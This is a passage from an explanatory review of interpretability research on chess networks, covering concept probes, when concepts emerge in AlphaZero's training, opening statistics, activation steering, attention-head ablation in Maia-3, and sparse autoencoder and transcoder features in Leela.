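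The piece weights were fitted using only positions where the two sides had different pieces. The fit minimises the average absolute error because squared errors gave piece values that were systematically too low. By 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled near the textbook values.

They then replaced the piece counts with six Stockfish terms: material, imbalance, mobility, king safety, threats and space. They divided each term by its standard deviation, so that each weight shows the effect of a typical change in its term and the six weights can be compared. In the preprint, material begins to matter at 16,000 steps, and king safety, threats and mobility at 32,000. In the 2022 journal version, which uses three training runs and adds confidence intervals, the weights of material and space differ clearly from zero at 2,000 steps. Those of king safety, threats and mobility do so after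 8,000, but grow substantially only from 32,000. Imbalance gets a small weight at 32,000 steps, which soon drops back to about zero.

Material still appears before king safety and mobility in the revised results, but when each concept appears depends on whether one looks for its first detectable effect or for a large one. The difference is clearest for space, which the preprint describes as emerging late with a low weight, while the journal version lists it among the first two terms to have any effect.

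The weights also don't show what the network computes. When two concepts often occur together, a fit can give most of the weight to one even if the network responds to both. Imbalance, which includes the bishop pair, overlaps with material in this way, so its weight of zero doesn't prove that the bishop pair has no effect on AlphaZero's evaluation.

Pálsson and Björnsson used a similar method on Stockfish 14.1 in *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*. They had only the finished network, so they could not date anything. Its piece values were close to the textbook ones, and pawns gained value relative to the other pieces as the game went on. They also calculated how much each hand-written term contributes to a prediction of the network's evaluation. A term's contribution depends on which others are already in the prediction, so they averaged it over many combinations,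 which gives a quantity known as a Shapley value. For comparison, they did the same for the old formula:

| Term | Contribution to r², network | Contribution to r², old formula |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Material | 0.412 | 0.573 |
| Winnable | 0.187 | 0.147 |
| Passed pawns | 0.055 | 0.045 |
| Imbalance | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| Mobility | 0.023 | 0.035 |
| King safety | 0.019 | 0.086 |
| Threats | 0.004 | 0.012 |
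| Space | 0.002 | 0.008 |

The ranking of the contributions is probably more reliable than their sizes. The contributions should add up to the total r², and for the old formula all thirteen do add up to 1. For the network they add up to 0.75, but Pálsson and Björnsson report a total r² of less than 0.5.

Material comes first for both AlphaZero and Stockfish's network. King safety is an important predictor for the trained AlphaZero but contributes little for Stockfish. The studies use different positions, sets of terms and measures of importance, so the difference in king safety could come from the networks or from the methods.

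In probes of the network itself, every concept was easier to read after the first layer than from the input, though only slightly for space. In separate probes for different stages of the game, "winnable" and passed pawns became easier to read as pieces left the board. King safety and threats were generally hard to read at any stage.

### Opening moves

If AlphaZero learns what pieces are worth around 20,000 steps into training, its choice of moves should change soon afterwards. The opening is a convenient place to check this, since every game starts from the same position. For the first 25,000 steps, the policy gives all twenty first moves roughly the same probability. Then it quickly starts to favour moving the king's pawn or the queen's pawn two squares, the two most popular first moves among people. The king's pawn move goes from one option among twenty to an established choice within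 10,000 steps.

Black's replies to a king's pawn opening change in the same period. Human players usually choose one of four pawn moves. Together, these start with 20% of the policy's probability, as they would if all twenty legal moves were equally likely, and they reach 80% between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps. In another position, the probabilities of two White moves rise at about the same time, but one falls again almost at once.

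McGrath and colleagues conclude that the network learns in a natural sequence, starting with the value of the pieces, then acquiring basic opening knowledge in a short burst and refining it over hundreds of thousands of steps. The burst coincides with the rise in many of the probe scores, but this doesn't show that one causes the other, since both would also happen if the network were getting better at everything.

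### Comparison with human chess history

People also changed their minds about the opening, over about five centuries. To compare the two histories, McGrath and colleagues calculated the entropy of the first move, which measures how varied the choice is:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the different moves. If a player always makes the same move, the entropy is 0 bits. If all twenty are equally likely, it is 4.32 bits. Raising 2 to the power of the entropy turns it into an equivalent number of equally likely moves:

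| | Entropy | Equivalent number of moves |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaZero, start of training | 4.32 bits | 20 |
| AlphaZero, end of training (average of three runs) | 2.86 bits | 7.3 |
| Recorded human games, 1400–1800 | 0.33 bits | 1.3 |
| Top-level human games, end of the 20th century | 1.87 bits | 3.7 |

AlphaZero tried a wide range of first moves early in training and later settled on fewer, whereas human players' range grew over time. Early players nearly always opened with the king's pawn, and other first moves became common only much later.

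The starting points explain much of this contrast. AlphaZero's entropy started at its maximum, so it could only fall. The entropy of the early human games was already close to zero, so it had little room to do anything but rise. McGrath and colleagues note that AlphaZero's data include its games as a beginner, while the human data reflect the collective knowledge of fairly expert players. The human games therefore have no equivalent of AlphaZero's first 25,000 steps. Only 135 games in the database date from before 1800, the oldest played in Valencia in 1475.

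The final numbers are not directly comparable either. AlphaZero learned from quick games with added randomness, so its policy gives some probability to every first move, including moves it would rarely play when using search. For the same reason, McGrath and colleagues warn against giving much weight to its preference, late in training, for opening with the queen's pawn.

The Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, is a better test of whether there is a single path. After White's third move, many experts consider two replies equally good. One is a small pawn move, a6. The other is the knight move Nf6, known as the Berlin defence, which people long thought slightly worse until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Four training runs of AlphaZero ended with these probabilities:

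| Reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight to f6 (Berlin) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |
| Bishop to c5 | 0.7% | 0.8% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Each reply became the strong favourite in two runs. A learner that rated the moves as equal might be expected to split its probability between them. Self-play may work against this, because a move that the search already favours appears in more training games, and the network then learns to favour it more. So even copies of the same system can develop differently at this level of detail.

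### Kramnik's reading of the games

Probes and opening statistics cover only what the researchers chose to measure. To get a broader view, they had checkpoints play each other and gave Kramnik 100 games from each pairing. He wrote his assessments before seeing the other results, though he is a co-author of the paper.

The version trained for 32,000 steps won all 100 games against the 16,000-step version. Kramnik thought the 16,000-step version evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. The 64,000-step version beat the 32,000-step version with 79 wins, 20 draws and one loss. He thought the main difference between these two was king safety, because the 32,000-step version underestimated its opponent's attacks and overestimated its own.

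Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, he found that the newer version judged much better which attacks would work. It could accept a piece that its opponent had sacrificed for an attack, defend, and win with the extra material. He saw less difference in quiet positions and endgames. (The published result for this pairing, 52 wins, 20 draws and 8 losses, adds up to only 80 games, so at least one number must be wrong.)

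His account agrees well with the value predictions, in which material also comes first and king safety becomes more important later. His account is useful evidence because it doesn't depend on Stockfish's definition of king safety or on a linear probe.

Kramnik also had the impression that AlphaZero learned tactics before positional play. Tactics are short forcing sequences that win material or give mate, while positional play aims at advantages that take many moves to matter. McGrath and colleagues suggest a reason. An untrained policy spreads its probability over all moves, so the search can't look far ahead, and positional plans need a long view. To test the idea, Kramnik chose ten tactical openings and ten positional ones, and the checkpoints played 1,000 games from each set:

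| Newer version against older | Openings | Newer won | Drawn | Older won | Elo lead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | tactical | 82.3% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 365 |
| 64,000 against 32,000 steps | positional | 76.6% | 22.2% | 1.2% | 343 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | tactical | 53.7% | 33.8% | 12.5% | 152 |
| 128,000 against 64,000 steps | positional | 37.8% | 58.4% | 3.8% | 123 |

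In both matches, the newer version's lead is larger in the tactical openings, which McGrath and colleagues call circumstantial evidence for Kramnik's view. This evidence is weak because positional openings lead to more draws, which shrink an Elo lead. Among decisive games, the newer version won a larger share in the positional openings than in the tactical ones (98% against 95% in the first match, and 91% against 81% in the second). Even if tactical skill did improve more between these checkpoints, that would not show that it came first.

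### How far the dates depend on the training run

McGrath and colleagues repeated all their what-when-where plots on a second AlphaZero training run, which started from different random weights, and found that concept development was remarkably consistent. The piece values also converged in all three runs they tested. The runs differ mostly in the choice between moves of similar quality, as in the Ruy Lopez.

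All these runs used the same training settings, and step counts mean little without them. By step 25,000, when the familiar openings start to appear, the system has updated its game-playing network 25 times. McGrath and colleagues expect that more or less frequent updates would make the openings appear earlier or later. They ruled out the simple explanation that the openings took this long because the network was still learning from random games. Training starts with a million positions from such games but gets through that many in fewer than 250 steps.

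The learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, may also affect the later dates. It drops to a tenth of its value after 100,000 steps, and again at 300,000, 500,000 and 700,000. The total score levels off at about 128,000 steps, and material starts to fade from the late layers after 100,000. Both changes come soon enough after the first drop to suggest a link. McGrath and colleagues kept to the settings that had produced the strongest player, so nobody knows whether a different schedule would shift these dates.

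### The order of learning in other networks

Other self-taught networks can show whether concepts appear in the same order in different systems, even if the timing differs. The closest match is a family of Leela networks with AlphaZero's architecture, which Hammersborg and Strümke probed in 2023. They used twelve checkpoints from its training, most of them early. Check was the first concept to become clearly readable, and threats to either player's queen followed soon after.

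Concepts appeared in a different order on smaller boards. In their 2022 study, Hammersborg and Strümke trained one network on a 4×5 board with 25,000 games of self-play, and another on a 6×6 board with 200,000. The 4×5 network learned material first, then threats to the opponent's queen after about 30 of its 100 rounds of training, and mate threats after about 50. Check remained hard to detect in the network throughout training, yet the network learned to draw almost every game, which is the correct result on that board with best play. A concept that appears first in one network can therefore barely appear in another, even if the second network plays its own version of the game well.

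The 6×6 network developed a representation of check during training that probes could detect. But probes could already detect material and mate threats before training began. Hammersborg and Strümke attribute this to the network's larger size and to the way its layers copy activations forward. Without the scores from step 0, high scores for these two concepts at the end of training would have been misleading.

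Material may appear early in training because it predicts the result even in very bad games. A beginner that moves almost at random wins mainly by checkmating by accident, which happens more often for the side with more pieces because it controls more squares. King safety can only start to matter once the opponent knows how to attack. This explanation would apply to any system that learns from the results of its own games, whatever its architecture.

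In Hex, Lovering and colleagues found no obvious order in which concepts emerged. They probed 21 checkpoints for nine patterns, and simple and complex ones developed in parallel. Even the layout of the board, meaning which cells are neighbours, became detectable at about the same time as the patterns built on it. But all Hex pieces are alike, so the game has no counterpart to material, the one concept whose early appearance is well established in chess.

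In the Hex study, Lovering and colleagues also found that the complete system, including its search, began to use patterns successfully before probe scores rose. They conclude that the search finds a pattern first and the network learns it later by imitating the search. If the same is true in chess, what-when-where plots show when the network learned a concept, and AlphaZero as a whole may have been able to use it earlier.

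The 2023 Leela results agree with those from AlphaZero, which is good evidence that the findings are not an accident of one training run or of DeepMind's code. It is weaker evidence about learners in general, because the two systems have the same design and the same kind of training. Both studies also use sparse linear probes. If some concepts are easier to detect with these probes, they will seem to come first in every network, whatever the network learned first. The value predictions and Kramnik's assessment don't have this problem, so the evidence that material is learned early is stronger than the evidence for the order of, say, check and queen threats.

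In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson found that the accuracy of linear probes was a somewhat unreliable guide to a concept's importance. They trained weakened versions of Stockfish's network, each time removing all positions with a particular concept from the training data, and measured the concept's importance by how much worse the resulting engine played. The concepts included having a queen when the opponent has none, and having exactly five pawns on dark squares, which they made up as an example of a useless concept. In his doctoral thesis, *Útskýringar fyrir Gervigreinda Leikjaspilunar Agenta*, Pálsson (2024) describes probe accuracy and importance as only moderately correlated.

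## Testing whether the network uses the concept

A probe can detect a concept that the network never uses, so researchers test for use separately, mainly in three ways. They can shift the activations along a concept vector and see whether the move changes as expected, which shows whether the later layers respond to that direction. They can remove part of the network, which shows whether a move's score depends on that part, though not what the part computes. They can also build positions in which the right move depends on the concept. A network that finds the move can act on the concept, but not necessarily through the direction that a probe found.

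### Amplifying a concept

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, amplified concepts in AlphaZero's network. They replaced the activations z of one layer with a mixture of z and the concept vector v, then let the network compute its policy from the result:

new activations = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v

The bars stand for the length of a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The ratio of the lengths gives the push the same relative size for every position and every concept. The setting α, which runs from 0 to 1, controls how much of the original activation is replaced, and β controls the size of the replacement. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.01, the network keeps half of each original activation, and the push is 1% as long as what remains. With the same β, the push is 9% as long as what remains when α is 0.9, and none of the original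 activation remains when α is 1.

The puzzles came from the Strategic Test Suite, which has 100 positions for each of 15 themes, such as knight outposts, open files and king activity. Schut and colleagues used 14 of the themes. They counted how often the policy's top-ranked move was one of the accepted solutions, with and without amplification, and reported the relative change. If the network solved 60 puzzles without amplification and 63 with it, the improvement would be 5%. They ran the test at the last two layers before the network splits into policy and value, and at the first layer of the policy branch.

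Schut and colleagues obtained a vector for each puzzle theme by contrasting lines of play that AlphaZero's search selected with lines it rejected. A vector fits well if it also separates such lines in positions not used to fit it. Amplifying a theme's vector could improve the network's score on that theme's puzzles, and better-fitting vectors improved it more.

This is good evidence that the later layers respond to these directions. If any small disturbance helped, the badly fitting vectors should have worked as well as the others. The comparison isn't perfect, because the well-fitting and badly fitting vectors also represent different themes, and some themes may be easier to improve. The formula also shrinks the original activations. That alone could change the preferred move, since the policy branch adds constants that don't shrink with them.

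What the vectors represent is less clear. A vector that separates good lines from bad ones in outpost puzzles may partly represent that the game is going well, which would be useful in puzzles of every theme. Amplifying the outpost vector in open-file puzzles would help settle this. If the network improved as much on those as on outpost puzzles, the vector would have little to do with outposts in particular.

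### Side effects and excessive pushes

The main difficulty with such interventions is that concepts are entangled, so changing one changes others. In the made-up layer with three activations from the first section, the weights (1, 0, −1) detected whether the player to move has both bishops. Position C, with activations (2, 2, 3), scores −1, meaning no. Adding the vector (1, 0, −1) changes the activations to (3, 2, 2), which score 1, meaning yes. But if the network computes mobility from the same layer with the weights (1, 1, 0), the mobility score also rises, from 4 to 5. This happens whenever two concept vectors are not at right angles.

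A strong push can also move the activations outside the range that the network ever produces. Adding the bishop vector to position C four times gives (6, 2, −1). AlphaZero's layers set every negative number to zero, so no position could produce the −1, and the later layers were never trained on such a value. Even a weaker push can create an impossible combination, in which one part of the activations indicates two bishops and another part still indicates one. A strange move after such a push may therefore have nothing to do with the concept.

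Schut and colleagues measured the effect of stronger pushes when they chose β. These are the percentages of puzzles solved for two randomly chosen themes:

| Where they pushed | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 | β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second-last layer before the split | 58.6 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 56.8 | 55.0 |
| Last layer before the split | 60.4 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 58.0 | 55.8 |
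| Policy branch | 59.4 | 58.6 | 53.9 | 47.8 | 40.3 |

The results barely change up to β = 0.1, then get worse as the push toward the concept gets stronger. In the policy branch, the network ends up solving a third fewer puzzles. Only small pushes are usable, so a failure to improve play is also hard to interpret. The push may have been too weak to matter or already strong enough to do damage.

The concepts are entangled with one another. Schut and colleagues scored sample positions for 1,371 concept vectors, including human concepts and ones they had extracted from AlphaZero. They dropped 580 whose scores had a correlation above 0.99 with another vector's. For the remaining 791, they tested whether each concept's score helped to predict each other concept's score, given all the rest. It did for 29% of the possible links, compared with about 5% expected by chance.

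The number of near-duplicates overstates the problem, partly because many Stockfish terms have separate versions for White, for Black and for the difference between them, each repeated for the middlegame and the endgame. The links are also between scores, and two concepts can occur together on the board even if the network stores them separately. In that case, pushing one concept would not change the other, but it would produce a combination that rarely arises in the network.

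### Removing attention heads

Removing a component doesn't require a concept vector. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, used this method on Maia-3, a transformer that predicts what human players would do. It takes a player's rating as an input, so one network can imitate both beginners and experts. The rating enters as a mixture of two learned vectors:

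skill input = γ × weak + (1 − γ) × strong, where γ = (5000 − rating)/5000

At a rating of 700, the input is 86% weak, and at 2500 it is half weak and half strong. The network's weights stay the same, so any difference in how it processes a position must come from this input.

Maia-3 has eight layers, each with 16 attention heads, which are separate copies of the attention mechanism that can each learn to connect squares in a different way. Litman removed the 128 heads one at a time, at 19 ratings from 700 to 2500, and recorded how much the raw score of a given move changed. He summarized the results as an average depth:

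average depth = sum of (layer number × effect) / sum of effects

Suppose removing the heads in layer 2 has a total effect of 3 and removing those in layer 5 has a total effect of 1. The average depth is then (2 × 3 + 5 × 1)/4, or 2.75. If the effect in layer 5 grows to 3, the average rises to 3.5, although the effect in layer 2 is still 3.

The moves were forks, which attack two pieces at once. Litman used only forks of the king and queen, which win the queen because the opponent has to deal with the check first. He collected 500 such positions from online games for each of four forking pieces. For the main result, he kept only those in which the fork was the network's first choice at every rating. Between ratings of 700 and 2500, the average depth rose by 0.88 layers for knight forks and by 0.52 to 0.55 layers for pawn, bishop and rook forks. It rose at each of the 18 steps for all four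 pieces. More than half of the increase for knights came between 700 and 1100.

Much of this shift also appears in moves that aren't forks. The best other move in the same positions shifted 0.22 to 0.29 layers deeper, and moves that simply lose a piece shifted by 0.21 to 0.32. The piece-losing moves also rule out the explanation that depth increases with the network's confidence in a move, since the network assigns them lower probability as the rating rises. A higher rating therefore seems to make deeper heads more important for moves in general, but forks shift further than these other moves.

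To see what is special about forks, Litman edited the positions. Moving the enemy king to a nearby safe square, for example, leaves a knight move that attacks only the queen. The shifts in depth, in layers, were:

| Piece | Fork of king and queen | Attack on two other pieces | Check only | Attack on queen only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knight | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Bishop | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
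| Rook | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.29 |

Litman points out that the knight fork shifts by more than the check and the queen attack combined, which would be consistent with the network treating a fork as more than the sum of its parts. For rooks, the fork shifts by less than the two combined. But every number in the table includes the general shift of about a quarter of a layer, so adding two of them counts it twice. After the general shift is subtracted from each number, the fork exceeds the sum for all three pieces.

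The shift is visible in individual heads. One head in layer 2 contributes about the same amount to forks at every rating. Two heads in layers 5 and 7 contribute four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700, and at 2500 they account for 30% of the total effect. The one in layer 5 connects squares that are a knight's move apart. Litman suggests that the early head does a simple calculation that all forks need, such as locating the valuable pieces, and that the deeper heads add more specialised calculations.

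Testing Maia-3 only at a rating of 700 would therefore have identified different components as important for forks than testing it only at 2500. The depths at which probes find a concept may also depend on the rating tested. Greater depth in the network also doesn't mean looking further ahead in the game. Solutions to mate-in-one, mate-in-two and mate-in-three puzzles shifted by similar amounts, and moves that begin with a sacrifice shifted no more than the alternatives.

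Removing one head at a time can make important heads look unimportant, because if two heads do the same job, removing either may change little. Removing a head's output can also produce activations outside the normal range, as a strong push can. Litman checked the result without removing anything, by passing each layer's activations through the network's output stage to see what score the fork would get at that point. The fork reached 75% of its final score in a later layer at higher ratings, which agrees with the main finding.

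### Positions that require the concept

Testing behaviour avoids these problems because it does not alter the network. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering and colleagues tested separately whether their Hex agent represents a pattern and whether it can use that pattern. They measured representation with probes, trained and tested on 2,500 boards for each pattern. To test use, they built 100 positions per pattern in which the agent would lose unless it played the pattern correctly.

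The simplest pattern is the bridge, a pair of pieces with two gaps between them. Each test position has a bridge somewhere on the board, with its ends connected to the agent's two edges. The opponent has a chain that would win if it broke through, and random extra pieces make the position legal. The opponent plays into one gap, and the agent has to answer in the other.

By the end of training, the agent could use all seven patterns of this kind to win. Two further patterns involve cells that a player should not fill, such as a "dead" cell, which cannot affect the result no matter who fills it. The agent still made useless moves in 25% of the tests of these two patterns. Probes also detected them less well, so the measures of representation and use agree about where the agent is weak.

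But the useless moves don't prove that the agent can't recognise a dead cell. Its training rewards winning, no matter how long it takes. In one won endgame that Lovering and colleagues examined, most moves had a value above 0.98, and the agent took longer than necessary in 49 of 100 continuations. They therefore designed the other tests so that the agent's moves would decide whether it won or lost. When they left out the opponent's threatening chain, the agent passed the tests less often, probably because it could take longer and still win.

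They also tested the search and the policy network separately. The search passed earlier in training than the policy network, which fits the finding that the agent used patterns before probes could read them well. The correct move's score started to stand out from the others some time before the agent began choosing that move, so a pass/fail test makes learning look more sudden than it is.

A pass shows that the agent can handle the pattern, but not how. The search could find the right reply by ruling out moves that lose, without any general concept of a bridge. All seven winning patterns also require the agent to stop an opponent who is about to connect, so a single skill might be enough for all of them. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge that they did not establish a causal link. They could have checked whether the agent fails on the same boards as the probe. If it did, that would be stronger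 evidence of a link than the fact that both measures improve during training.

### Unfamiliar positions

Another way to test a concept is to remove the patterns that normally accompany it. Lomasov and colleagues did this with 240 positions from Fischer Random, or Chess960, the variant with a shuffled back rank. Experts rated above 2200 labelled the positions, which came from high-level games. The network, a transformer with 270 million parameters, plays close to amateur level in this variant.

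They tried three kinds of probe. One was a sparse vector that should give positions with the concept a higher score than positions without it. The others were a sparse logistic probe and a small neural network. Averaging their published results over the six concepts gives these accuracies, in percent:

| Training → test positions | Sparse vector | Logistic probe | Small network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
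| Standard → standard | 82.1 | 76.5 | 62.5 |
| Standard → Chess960 | 73.9 | 69.3 | 55.1 |
| Both → both | 82.8 | 75.4 | 64.1 |
| Chess960 → Chess960 | 72.0 | 65.3 | 59.5 |

All three probes score seven or eight points lower on average on Chess960 than on standard chess. The loss for individual concepts ranges from 1.5 to 11.7 points, a lower range than the "10-20%" in the paper's abstract. Training on both kinds of position gives better results, but most of the positions in that test come from standard chess, so the improvement doesn't show that the loss on Chess960 has gone away.

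Accuracy also falls with depth. In standard chess, the logistic probe is right 70 to 85% of the time at layers 2 and 5 of the network's 18, but only 50 to 65% at layer 15. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. When probes for central pawn play were trained on standard positions and tested on Chess960, their accuracy fell from 75% at layer 2 to below 50% at layer 15.

The fall in accuracy may be due to where Lomasov and colleagues looked for the concepts, rather than a drift away from human ideas. The network receives the position and a candidate move as 79 tokens, but the sparse vector and the logistic probe read only the token from which the network computes its output for the move. By layer 15, that token may contain little beyond how good the move is, while other tokens still contain the concept. The small network did read all 79 tokens, and its accuracy also fell with depth. But this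 is weak evidence that the information is gone, because the small network had twice as many weights to fit as the other probes, with only about 100 examples of each concept, and did poorly even in standard chess.

None of these probes tests whether the network uses the concepts. Probe accuracy and the network's play both get worse in Chess960, as one would expect if the network relied on the concepts, but unfamiliar positions could also harm each independently. The probes still detect the concepts fairly well in positions that the network plays badly, with 74% accuracy for the sparse vector. The network may represent the concepts in these positions without using them properly, or it may play badly for another reason, such as miscalculating tactics. A more direct test would measure how often the network finds the right move for each theme in the labelled Chess960 positions.

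### Solutions that the network discards

A network can work out the right move and then play another. There is evidence that chess networks look ahead to future moves, and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* describes 8,648 puzzles in which a Leela transformer seems to look ahead correctly but still plays the wrong move. Passing each layer's activations through the policy output showed that an earlier layer preferred the winning move and the final layer did not. The later moves of the winning line were still readable, and interfering with the flow of information about them made the winning move less likely. In 97% of the puzzles, the network's value output rated the position after the winning move higher than the position after the move it chose. Most of the solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68% of cases the network replaced the winning move with a quiet one. The researchers suspected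 that a learned preference for safety was responsible, so they pushed the activations in a direction that gives less weight to the opponent's threats. This recovered 71.7% of the puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000, it raised the share solved from 88.6% to 92.4%, a much larger gain than random pushes produced. It also solved a third of the puzzles that no layer had solved before, but made the network fail 129 that it had previously solved. The push therefore probably makes the network play more boldly in general, which helps in puzzles because so many of them require a sacrifice. A preference for safety is still a plausible cause of the discarded solutions, but how the network implements it is unknown.

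## Finding features without human labels

Probes can only find concepts that someone has defined, so they miss anything a chess network computes that players have never named. McGrath and colleagues also warn that using a fixed list of human concepts biases the resulting picture of the network towards that list. Unsupervised methods instead split the network's activations into recurring parts without using chess labels, and a person then tries to work out what each part represents.

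The simplest approach is to examine one activation at a time. McGrath and colleagues used 1.4 million positions from grandmaster games to measure how strongly each activation varies with whether a given piece is on a given square. One activation for the square e4 responds to opposing central pawns in all 20 layers. Another responds to an enemy bishop in the first layer, but to a knight on c3 by the last. These correlations can mislead. One first-layer activation for e4 appears to respond to rooks on a1 and a8, although information from those corners can't reach e4 in one layer. It detects a pattern of central pieces common in certain openings, when the rooks are still on their starting squares.

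### Factorising AlphaZero's activations

Non-negative matrix factorisation looks for patterns that involve many activations at once. Each layer of AlphaZero's network has 256 activations for every square, and none of them is negative. McGrath and colleagues approximated each square's 256 numbers as a weighted sum of 36 factors, each of which is also a list of 256 numbers:

activations of a square ≈ w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₃₆f₃₆

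The factors f are the same for every square and every position, while the weights w differ. None of these numbers may be negative, so the factors can't cancel each other out, which encourages a division into separate parts. For example, if each square has three activations and the two factors are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 3, 1), a square with activations (2, 3, 5) has weights 2 and 1, because twice the first factor plus the second is (2, 3, 5).

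To find the factors for a layer, McGrath and colleagues took 10,000 random positions (640,000 squares) and minimised the total squared error of the approximation. Repeating this for all 20 layers gave 720 factors. To interpret a factor, they displayed its 64 weights on the board and looked for what the highlighted squares shared. This assumes that the activations for a square describe that square and its surroundings. The network's design makes this more likely but does not guarantee it.

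Some factors are easy to interpret. One from an early layer marks squares that the player's pieces could reach diagonally, up to three squares away and only towards the upper right. The short range reflects the limited reach of the early convolutions. Another factor shows the opponent's diagonal moves. One in the third layer counts how many enemy pieces can move to each square, which would help calculate exchanges. Another seems to mark good moves, with a high weight on an undefended enemy queen.

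Most factors in the later layers remained unexplained. McGrath and colleagues suggest that 36 may be the wrong number of factors, that the activations may no longer line up with the squares, or that the factors may be too complex to understand without first understanding the earlier layers. The interpretations they did offer fit most of the random positions shown, but they would consider an interpretation definitive only after a quantitative test, ideally by changing the position and checking whether the factor responds as expected.

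### Sparse dictionaries

Thirty-six factors are very few if a layer represents hundreds or thousands of different things. Under the superposition hypothesis, summarised in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025), a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. A single neuron then contributes to many features, so it responds in unrelated situations. If the hypothesis is right, a useful list of features has to be longer than the list of activations.

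A sparse autoencoder learns such a list, called a dictionary. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), which uses chess and Othello models because known facts about the board can serve to grade a dictionary, gives the basic equation:

activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + … + b

Each d is a feature's direction, each f is how active that feature is, and b is a constant. The equation resembles the factorisation above, but the dictionary has many more features than activations, and only a few f's are nonzero at a time. The directions may also contain negative numbers, so the method works on transformers, whose activations can be negative. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sum of the f's, much like the L1 penalty on a probe's weights.

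Poupart (2024), in *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, applied sparse autoencoders to Leela's convolutional network. The dictionary had 2,048 features for 256 activations, with about 73 active at a time, and reached an r² of 0.81. Poupart wanted to separate features that two lines of play share from features that distinguish a good line from a bad one, but the separation didn't work well. A probe using only the distinguishing features identified good lines with 57.5% precision, compared with 54.1% for the shared ones. One feature seemed to relate to piece safety and another to threats by rooks, but Poupart had picked these examples by hand. Other features didn't help explain chess, including one that was active mostly on the corner square a1 and one that had in effect memorised a single line of play.

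Monroe and colleagues trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on two middle layers of an early version of Maia-3, the network that predicts human moves. To avoid picking examples by hand, they published the first 20 features from each layer, which is close to a random sample because the order is arbitrary. Many of the features correspond to forks, pins and similar tactics. The researchers couldn't make sense of some features from the positions that activated them most, but understood them once they could see which squares were responsible. They call these results preliminary.

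### Replacing Leela's layers with sparse ones

A sparse autoencoder describes what the activations contain at one point in the network, but not how the network computed them. Lin and colleagues addressed this in April 2026 by decomposing BT4, a 15-layer Leela transformer. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between squares, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each square separately. Lin and colleagues trained a sparse substitute for each part.

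The substitute for an MLP is a transcoder. It receives the same input x as the MLP, 1,024 numbers for one square, and learns to predict the MLP's output y:

z = TopK(W_E x + b_E)

y ≈ W_D z + b_D

The first line computes 16,384 feature activations and sets all but the 30 largest to zero. The second line adds up the directions of the remaining features, each multiplied by its activation. Training adjusts the numbers in W_E, W_D and the two b's. A transcoder imitates a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder reproduces its own input. The transcoder's features therefore show what the MLP responds to and what it then adds.

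The attention part needs a different substitute because it combines information from several squares. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, published in 2025, introduced one called low-rank sparse attention, or Lorsa. That paper starts from the problem that an ordinary attention head may take part in several unrelated operations, just as a neuron can. Lorsa uses thousands of much simpler heads, which Lin and colleagues call features, and each of them transfers only a single number from one square to another. The activation of a feature on square i is

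zᵢ = Aᵢ₁v₁ + Aᵢ₂v₂ + … + Aᵢ₆₄v₆₄

Here vⱼ is the number the feature computes from square j, and Aᵢⱼ is the attention weight from square i to square j. The 64 weights from each square are positive and add up to 1. The feature then multiplies its activation by a fixed direction and adds the result to the activations for square i.

The terms of this sum show which squares the information came from. Suppose a feature on h7 gives d3 an attention weight of 0.5 and a value of 6, gives h3 a weight of 0.3 and a value of 1, and gets nothing from the other squares. Its activation is 3 + 0.3 = 3.3, and 91% of that comes from d3. If there is a bishop on d3, the feature may be carrying the information that the bishop attacks h7.

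Lin and colleagues trained the substitutes on 800 million squares from online games, the equivalent of 12.5 million positions. This produced a dictionary of nearly half a million features for the whole network. Every substitute explains more than 60% of the variance in the output it imitates (the same measure as a probe's r²). The attention substitutes in the middle layers are the least accurate, so the dictionary could be missing a good part of the computation there.

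### Checking what the features mean

Three chess players, with ratings from above 1000 to above 2100, scored how consistently each feature responded to the same kind of thing, on a scale from 1 to 5. They also rated complexity. The players did not know which type of feature they were looking at.

| Type | Consistency | Complexity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder features | 4.15 | 2.25 |
| Lorsa features | 3.73 | 2.54 |
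| Single MLP neurons | 2.05 | 1.45 |

Sparse features are clearly easier to interpret than neurons. The Lorsa score may be too low, since the players could not see which squares contributed to each activation. But a feature that only detects knights would also be very consistent, and the complexity scores suggest that many features are fairly simple.

For 21 features, Lin and colleagues also wrote a rule that says where the feature should be active. Precision is the share of the feature's activations that fit the rule. Recall is the share of squares fitting the rule on which the feature is active. A feature for enemy knights scored 100% on both. Two others had high precision but low recall:

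| Feature | Rule | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transcoder feature in the last layer | Start square of the network's preferred move | 88.0% | 1.7% |
| Lorsa feature in a middle layer | Squares of the same colour as the one the player's king is on | 100% | 8.6% |

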